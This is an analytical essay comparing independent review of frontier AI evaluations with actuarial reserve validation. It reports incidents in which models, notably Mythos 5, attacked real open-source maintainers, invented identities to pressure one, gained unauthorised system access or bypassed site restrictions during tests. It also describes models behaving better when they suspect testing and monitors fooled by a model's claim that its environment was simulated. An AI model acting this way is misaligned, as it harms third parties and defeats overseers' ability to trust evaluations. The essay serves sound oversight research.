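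In an earlier case, in October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its own evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated the model's capabilities was low. The omissions still mattered, because the number of attempts alone can determine an evaluation's result.

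Judgement has become more important in these evaluations. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it decided that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". An actuary who sets a development factor from three years of claims also relies on judgement, but has to show the board what happens if the factor is wrong.

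### OpenAI's advisory group and Google DeepMind's separate tests

OpenAI has a standing body to challenge evaluation results, the Safety Advisory Group. The group reviews reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommends a decision. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information, and the board can reverse the decision.

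OpenAI's group is closer to a second-line function than Anthropic's request for comments is, because it is a named body with a continuing job. But OpenAI's leaders choose its members and receive its advice. A member who thought a model too dangerous to release would have to persuade the leaders who appointed them, and those leaders may be keen to release it.

According to the system card that OpenAI published with its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, the group reviewed the results and concluded that neither model had reached the "High" level of capability in any category. The card doesn't record whether anyone disagreed.

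OpenAI also uses outside testers. *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes their work as a supplement to the company's own tests and gives the example of GPT-5, which outsiders tested for deception, hacking and the ability to work independently for long periods. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, ran similar tests on GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. Its *Scheming research* shows that it compared GPT-5.6 with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions of GPT-5.6.

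Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches certain danger levels needs a safety case, which is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company may release the model only after an appropriate governance body has accepted the argument. The framework doesn't name that body or mention what the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would see.

Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a process closer to the validation that EIOPA expects of insurers. People outside the development team ran "assurance evaluations" to inform the release decision. They gave the developers their general findings but kept the test questions secret, so that nobody could train the model to pass them. A validator at an insurer has the same advantage when working from the original claims records instead of the calculating team's file. However, the assurance evaluations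 dealt mainly with harmful content and bias, and Google described its tests for dangerous capabilities separately.

Google has also let outsiders examine models before the public could use them. In February and March 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the access included raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR looked for signs that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, and did not review any decision to release a model.

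### The scores of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of all twelve companies against 65 criteria. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

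The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, so at least seven of the twelve companies scored 0%. Only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven companies scored 0% for involving internal audit. Solvency II requires insurers to have both risk management and internal audit.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best answer on each criterion |
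|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The gap is widest for governance. Together, the twelve companies have already promised most of what the researchers wanted, but no single company has promised all of it, so each could copy from the others. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because other industries worked out long ago how to arrange governance, whereas developers are still inventing ways to analyse AI's risks. If so, a company could appoint a reviewer well before anyone agreed on how the reviewer should measure danger.

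The scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks. A developer with an excellent audit team would score 0% if its framework didn't mention the team, while a developer that promised an audit but never held it would score higher. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment existed more than how good it was.

Anthropic has since replaced the framework that earned it 34%. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, and the company had revised it four more times by July. The new framework kept the Responsible Scaling Officer and introduced the regular Risk Reports. It also commits Anthropic to regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy and a roughly annual third-party review. The third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

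Other commitments got weaker. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the new policy, the company sets out what the whole industry should do but says it cannot promise to do so alone, because less careful competitors might then set the pace of development. The new policy might well score higher than the original on governance and lower on how it treats risks.

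OpenAI's most visible change since the study has been bringing in outside assessors. They may prove more useful than an internal auditor, but they would not raise OpenAI's score on whether it has one.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

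METR will publish its assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Сизов also reports that Anthropic compares METR to bank examiners, whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

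METR had already done substantial work at Anthropic before the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an assessment that METR published on 5 November. METR spent eleven weeks at the company from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

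The question was how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Under the company's policy, one way a model can count as highly capable is if the pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Doubling means making two years of ordinary progress in one, so if improvements in computing power and methods normally produce a ninefold gain each year, the doubled pace would produce an 81-fold gain.

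METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's main index of capabilities were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The threshold of 2 falls within both ranges, so the company's choice of method could determine whether it has crossed the threshold, much as the choice between 1.25 and 1.35 determines how much the motor insurer owes.

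On the same day, METR published its opinion of part of Anthropic's August Risk Report (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time. Few insurance reviewers question a company's judgement so publicly. The opinion came more than two months after the report, although Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. The delay may be because METR did the review as part of its larger assessment.

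Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind the assessment. Bot Mutiny reports that METR said Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. For its review of the Risk Report, METR had agreed to let Anthropic redact any non-public information, a far broader power than the one announced in October. The work began in August, so it probably followed older terms. METR's next reports should show whether the narrower categories make a difference.

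A committee of the British House of Commons asked to see the missing information. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, arguing that it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The reasons are plausible, and a parliamentary committee is not a supervisor, but an insurer could not withhold the report behind its actuarial opinion from the Central Bank of Ireland on such grounds.

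METR took no payment for the assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm that will also place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a shared fund or the government. An insurer's outside actuary also depends on the insurer for fees, and the North American studies did not settle how much harm this does.

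### The four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own evaluations, so its job is the most like that of an actuary checking someone else's estimate.

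The next table compares two of these agreements with METR's agreement at Anthropic. The OpenAI terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
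|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of the company's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected evaluations, and transcripts of earlier tests and training |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
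| What the company can redact | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| May the assessor explain the effect of redactions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agreed, but was glad that OpenAI had let in credible organisations without being forced to.

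Apollo Research agreed not to publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. This condition would have mattered at RSA Insurance Ireland. If a claims handler had told a reviewer that the database figure for an injury claim was not the handler's, the reviewer would have needed the company's confirmation, or another source such as the reinsurance team's records, before publishing it. Apollo can still reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

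The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a large gap in what the public can learn. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but can't tell the public what it finds. It will send its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, and can raise disputes over access directly with the committee. This gives Transluce the channel to the board that EIOPA wants an insurer's key functions to have.

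Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is the least like an independent reviewer. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Both companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge is still voluntary. None of the announced terms gives an assessor the right to delay a release or requires the company to wait for an assessor's opinion before a release.

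Outsiders also cannot easily replace the employees who write up the results. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) says OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism does not show that any particular report was wrong. A European insurer that replaces the head of its actuarial function will soon have to give its supervisor the reasons, but OpenAI's reports have no equivalent signatory.

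### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce what it calls systemic risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission the power to enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. The Act leaves developers to decide who inside the company should review the evaluations.

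A code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail. Signing is voluntary but gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused. Signatories must send their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and report on each model's risks before releasing it.

Of all the current rules, the code's Safety and Security chapter comes closest to requiring an actuarial function. It asks signatories to assign four kinds of responsibility:

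- overseeing how the company handles systemic risk, usually at board level;
- managing the risks themselves;
- supporting and monitoring that work, including the risk assessments;
- assuring the board that the whole process is adequate.

The third and fourth tasks correspond to the second and third lines of the model that insurers use. The code presumes that a company has complied if, among other things, it gives the third task to a senior executive who does not also run the business activities that create the risk. The fourth should go to someone such as a head of internal audit, supported by an audit function or an equivalent.

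A signatory can still choose a different arrangement to suit its structure. The code also does not require any of these people to repeat an evaluation, test whether the elicitation was good enough or sign an opinion on the result. An auditor could truthfully assure the board that the company followed its testing process, even if that process gave the model only one attempt at each task.

The code relies mainly on outsiders for a second opinion on the model itself. Signatories should have qualified independent evaluators test a model as well as testing it themselves. They may skip the outside testing if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early enough and could not find anyone suitable. The second exception was probably unavoidable because there are so few qualified evaluators, but a company in a hurry may be tempted to use it.

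### Bills in Congress and two state laws

The United States has no federal requirement of this kind, but several have been proposed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require the Department of Energy to test advanced models.

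Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that outside evaluators would need no licence under the draft, and that the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. These proposals rely on bans, government tests or outside evaluators, and none includes an internal review function among its main provisions. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

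Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, though the company has promised to rewrite that part. The most important of those laws is California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively themselves, how they use third parties, and what internal governance makes sure all this happens.

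The law requires a developer to describe the review but does not name a reviewer or require one to be independent, so a developer could comply by writing that its chief executive reads the results. Stelling and colleagues add that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is unclear what would count as a violation. Because a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, the fine gives companies some reason to promise less.

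SB 53 does more for reviewers than Solvency II in one respect. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. Martin Ryan, RSA's signing actuary, said he had kept quiet because he expected to lose his job. A similar rule might have reduced that fear, or at least made it less convincing as a reason for staying silent.

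New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have required developers to make senior staff responsible for complying with the developer's own safety protocol, but it did not require them to make anyone responsible for checking the evaluations.

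The act places its new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's insurers and receives signed actuarial opinions on their reserves every year.

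## Applying the actuarial checks to an AI evaluation

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 hacking tasks and the model solves 30. The developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards if a model solves 40% or more. The testing team reports that the model is below the threshold and recommends releasing it. A reviewer then has to tell the board whether it can rely on the 30% result.

The European Commission wrote Article 272 for estimates of insurance claims, but its checks carry over fairly well to AI evaluations. Actuaries have written guidance on testing the AI models that insurers use for work such as pricing. The International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) recommends representative data, a controlled test environment and tests of extreme cases, where a model may have had few examples to learn from. The paper doesn't cover dangerous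 abilities, so the right-hand column below goes beyond its recommendations.

| Check | Question about an insurance reserve | Question about an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Does the chain ladder suit this business? | Do the tasks resemble the real danger? |
| Assumptions | Will claims grow as they did before? | Did the testers bring out the model's full ability? |
| Data | Are the claims records complete and correct? | Do the tasks work, and did the team report every run? |
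| Uncertainty | How far could claims exceed the estimate? | How different might the score be on other tasks? |
| Sensitivity | What if the third-year factor is 1.35? | What if the model gets better tools or more attempts? |
| Experience | Did customers report the claims we expected? | Did later users get more out of the last model than the testers did? |
| Change | Why is the reserve lower than last year's? | Did the score fall because of the model or the test? |

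### Whether the tasks measure the danger

An average can hide a high score in one area. Suppose 40 of the tasks involve websites and 60 involve other systems, and the model solves 26 of the first group and 4 of the second. Its average is 30%, but it scores 65% on websites and 7% on everything else, and an attacker would choose websites. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has seen this in practice. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) notes that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area does not show how much the model could help in another.

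The method matters even more when a test concerns behaviour. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues simulated the situation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). They gave the model up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person not involved in the exercise, then either let it carry on or asked it about the situation.

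The model usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds once it had about four pieces of evidence, but it still attacked in every run the researchers observed with all 16. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where their own answers acknowledged the harm. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models. Still, a developer that relied on a questionnaire about acceptable conduct would have got a much too favourable result.

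### Elicitation and models that recognise tests

The score of 30 reflects the model's full ability only if the testers brought out everything it could do. Suppose the reviewer asks a second team to give the model better tools and instructions, and it solves 45. UK AISI warns that using the same tasks for tuning and testing can make a model look more capable than it is, so the second team should develop the tools and instructions on separate practice tasks.

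A developer can easily miss this. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Refusals are another source of error. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in the research. A model that declines the work has no chance to sabotage it, so the result is weaker evidence about those two models. In a test of ability, a refusal counts as a failure, even though the model might be able to do the task if someone got past the refusal. The reviewer should therefore ask how many of the 70 failures were refusals.

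UK AISI points out that testing what a model will do is harder than testing what it can do, because testers have to establish whether it would misbehave if it had the opportunity. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Upstox reported that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 somewhat more compliant with safety expectations when it suspected a test, but did not think this was hiding important problems. Järviniemi and colleagues left the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their analysis because it recognised their simulation so often.

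A reviewer could ask the team to separate the runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test from those in which it doesn't. This check would be partial because the written reasoning doesn't include everything that affects a model's behavior.

### Impossible tasks

Suppose a colleague tries the tasks that the model failed and finds that ten are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing. Without those tasks, the original score becomes 30 out of 90 (33%), and the score with better elicitation becomes 45 out of 90 (50%).

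The reviewer must then check where the threshold came from. If the company chose 40% because human experts had solved 40 of the same 100 tasks, the threshold should rise to 44%, because the experts couldn't have solved the impossible tasks either. The reviewer should also look at the tasks the model solved. If it found the answers to five of them online, its true score is lower than reported.

A faulty task can distort a test of behaviour as well as a test of ability. In some runs of UK AISI's July test, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. AISI's *Incident Report* suggests that near-impossible tasks may push models towards breaking rules. But in other runs the model broke the rules even though it had everything it needed, so the mistake was only part of the cause. AISI is now adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended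 route.

### Runs that the team left out

The complete log of runs is probably the most useful thing a reviewer could ask for. Suppose the testing team ran all 100 tasks three times with different settings, and the model solved 30, 34 and 41. The team reported the 30 because it had used the same settings for the previous model. That is a reasonable justification, but the board would not have known that one run had crossed the threshold. The reviewer should also mention that the 41 may be partly due to luck, as the best of several scores usually is.

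A reviewer who checked only the marking would not discover the other two runs. They would count 30 successes in the file and agree with the team, much as a second actuary working from RSA's claims database could have agreed with its reserves. The log of runs should come from the computers that ran the tests, because the people who chose which runs to report could also leave runs out of a list.

Records can be incomplete even when no one has hidden anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, staff assembling files for METR noticed that the search had missed some transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February without knowing about the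 incident. After discovering it, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Before METR had reviewed anything, preparing a complete file for an outsider revealed that transcripts were missing.

Leaving results out can be the right decision if the report gives the reason, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with GPT-6 Astra. A vague description of a test is harder for a reader to notice. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic added a correction explaining that its testers had attacked only one key component of a monitoring system. A director who read only the first version could have overestimated how much of the system Anthropic had tested.

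### Sampling error and sensitivity

Another set of 100 similar tasks would probably have produced a slightly different score. If the tasks are like random draws from a large pool, the standard error of a 30% score is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the score, from 21% to 39%. The testing team could therefore truthfully tell the board that the whole range is below the threshold.

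That range accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks. The next table shows how the result changes when the reviewer varies the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Tasks solved | Score | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 39% |
| Without the impossible tasks | 30 of 90 | 33% | 24% to 43% |
| With better elicitation | 45 of 100 | 45% | 35% to 55% |
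| With both changes | 45 of 90 | 50% | 40% to 60% |

Removing ten faulty tasks makes a difference of 3 points, which is enough to bring the threshold within the range. Better elicitation makes a difference of 15 points, so the board should ask most of its questions about elicitation.

The ranges also assume that the results are independent. If the 100 tasks were 20 groups of five near-copies, and the model solved either all or none of each group, the range for the reported score would be about 10% to 50%. In AISI's July test, one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The later runs were therefore not independent, and anyone who treated them as independent would have been too confident in the result.

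Small samples have the same effect. When Järviniemi and colleagues added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). A true rate anywhere from 3% to 31% could plausibly have produced that result.

The score also depends on the number of attempts. If the model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, a team that allows one attempt will almost certainly record the task as unsolved. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

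Repeated attempts at a task may also not be independent, because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge may fail in the same way every time. The reviewer can check this by picking a few failed tasks at random and having the team run each one 100 times, which takes much less compute than repeating the whole test.

### A lower score than last time

Suppose the company's previous model solved 36 tasks and the new one solved 30. Since the last test, the team has replaced 20 easy tasks with harder ones, including the ten impossible tasks, so the board could be wrong to conclude from the lower score that the new model is less dangerous.

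The reviewer runs the old model on the new test, and it solves 20 tasks. It had solved 16 of the tasks that the team removed and can't solve any of the new ones. Changing the tasks therefore lowered the score by 16, and changing the model raised it by 10. An actuary explaining a fall in reserves has to separate the causes in the same way.

Apparent improvements in behaviour need similar care. In a simulated version of one of its incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took the action only after correctly describing the environment as simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the figures meant for real situations. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise thought that Claude Opus 5.5 might have done better than earlier models partly because it more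 often suspected that its conduct was being tested.

### The test environment

An AI model can act and cause harm during a test, whereas a reserve calculation can't harm anybody while an actuary is checking it. The reviewer therefore has to examine the test environment as well as the result.

In its July test, AISI compared two simulated computer networks by running seven models on them a total of 122 times. It gave the models internet access and had the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off to measure the most a capable attacker could achieve. In ten runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting its code, but the maintainer refused.

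AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being alert. The behaviour began on 25 July. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself, and AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic.

AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, had not reconsidered that risk quickly enough as models improved. A reviewer who looked only for changes in the test would have missed this, because the faulty assumption had not changed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

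Anthropic made the opposite mistake in its own tests. It told the models they had no internet access and believed this was true, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A reviewer would have had to try connecting to discover the error, because the test instructions clearly stated that there was no connection. A wider check described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* found other isolation faults that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

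Tests unrelated to hacking can also go wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company called the real-world effects minimal but cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

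The wording of the tasks was part of the problem. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the October report, says Anthropic thought clearer statements of the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network might have prevented some of the failures. But people give models ambiguous tasks every day, so a test that spelled out every limit, though safer to run, might reveal less about how the model behaves in ordinary use. It is better to keep some ambiguity and make sure that a mistake can't affect anyone outside the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) likewise argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

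The reviewer should also check the monitoring. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in its incidents, but the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, which involved Mythos 5. The model's reasoning described the environment as a simulation, and the monitors treated its actions as harmless. They relied on the account they were meant to check, as a validator does when starting from the calculating team's file.

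### What the reviewer would tell the board

A finding on the invented model might read as follows.

> The reported score of 30% is a correct count of one run, but the board should not rely on it to treat the model as below the 40% threshold. Ten of the 100 tasks are impossible, and the model solved 45 of the other 90 when a second team used better tools and instructions, developed on separate tasks. This is 50%, with a range of about 40% to 60% from sampling error alone, so the model has probably reached the threshold. The testing team left two runs out of its report, in which the model solved 34 and 41 tasks, because it wanted to match the settings of the previous test. It should have reported all three runs. The model may also be able to solve some of the tasks it failed. On one task it succeeds in about 2% of attempts, which implies an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 independent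 attempts. The review did not establish how many other tasks are like this. The reviewer tried to reach the internet from the test machines and could not. The score does not measure how likely anyone is to misuse the model or whether the safeguards would stop them. The reviewer recommends applying the stronger safeguards before release, then repairing the ten tasks and repeating the test. The head of testing disagrees, and considers the second team's tools better than most attackers could build. A note of the disagreement is attached.

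The finding gives the board a conclusion and shows which judgement that conclusion depends on. If the directors agree with the head of testing about the tools, the relevant score is 33%, and its range still includes the threshold. They would then have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

Developers have published documents of roughly this kind. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with one review by two named colleagues and another by METR.

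### No record of catastrophes

A critic could accept all these checks and still reject the comparison with insurance, because an actuary can check a reserve against later claims, while a reviewer who misjudges the risk of a catastrophe could be badly wrong for a whole career without finding out.

The arithmetic supports the critic. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a model causes a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. Ten years would pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time if the first expert is right, and about 99% of the time if the second is. Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help to choose between the two estimates. Ruling out the higher one with 95% confidence would take about 300 such years, but developers replace their models within months. A formal opinion on such a number might do harm by making a guess look like a calculation. UK AISI wrote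 in 2024 that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

Near misses provide some of the missing experience. After the July incident, AISI searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Near misses can also show that an earlier assessment was wrong. Anthropic admitted that its tests before release had not warned it of misconduct as severe as Mythos 5's. This is much like a reserve error, because there was an expectation, an outcome and a difference to investigate. Anthropic had never used a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, but it has since added one to its tests.

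But a company counts only the near misses it finds, and it found one of these eight months late... while looking for something else.

Retesting models after release gives a better record, though only of their ability. Suppose the company retested three earlier models a year after their release, using the best methods then available, and they solved 9, 12 and 15 more tasks than they had at first. An actuary would treat these gains like the later growth in a claims triangle. Adding the average gain of 12 to the new model's 30 gives an estimate of 42, which is above the threshold even though no one has yet tried better tools on the new model. Three models are too few for much confidence, and newer models may gain more than older ones did. But the record grows every year, faster than an insurer's record of what serious injuries eventually cost.

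Forecasts can produce evidence even sooner. Before each test, the team would write down a range it expected to contain the score nine times out of ten. If 8 of the next 20 scores fell outside their ranges, when about 2 should have, the board would know the team was overconfident. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) objected that no such track records existed and that there might be few generations of models left in which to build one. Their objection is a good reason to start recording forecasts and results without yet trusting the forecasts.

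Neither retesting nor forecasting measures the chance of harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. Such a model traces the steps from a source of danger to the harm and estimates how likely each step is.

In a hypothetical case, ten serious attackers a year try to misuse an AI model, and 5% of them get past its safeguards. The model can do what they want 30% of the time, and the target's defences fail 10% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives 0.015 successful attacks a year, or one every 67 years. If better elicitation raises the model's success rate to 45%, the estimate becomes one every 44 years. But attackers skilled enough to get past the safeguards are probably also better at beating the defences. If the defences fail against them 40% of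 the time, the original 30% success rate gives one attack every 17 years. In this example, the link between getting past the safeguards and beating the defences changes the estimate more than better elicitation does, and the evaluation provides no information about that link.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. Developers can't yet give such guarantees about a model's behaviour, because they don't design its inner workings part by part. They can come much closer to guaranteeing properties of the test environment, where engineers can cut a network connection and check that it is gone.

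Barnett and Thiergart's own answer to the lack of evidence is to make developers declare their assumptions. For an existing model, these include:

- the evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm;
- a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones;
- the testers have brought out the model's full ability.

Developers would publish the list of assumptions with their justifications, and outside experts would review it. If the justifications were inadequate, regulation could require development to stop. Barnett and Thiergart think that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, especially for models that might cause harm on their own initiative, so a strict version of the rule could stop a lot of development.

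The European actuarial standard also requires disclosure of key assumptions but lets the calculation go ahead. An insurer has already sold its policies and has to put some figure in its accounts, however poor the evidence. A developer that can't justify an assumption can usually postpone the release, which makes a stricter rule more reasonable for AI models than for reserves.

Declaring an assumption gives someone the chance to check it. "The test machines have no internet connection" would have been an obvious item for Anthropic's list, and it was false. "Models with safety training don't need an instruction to leave real people alone" would have been an obvious item for AISI's. Other assumptions, such as having thought of every route to harm, would stay on the list for years without anyone being able to confirm them.

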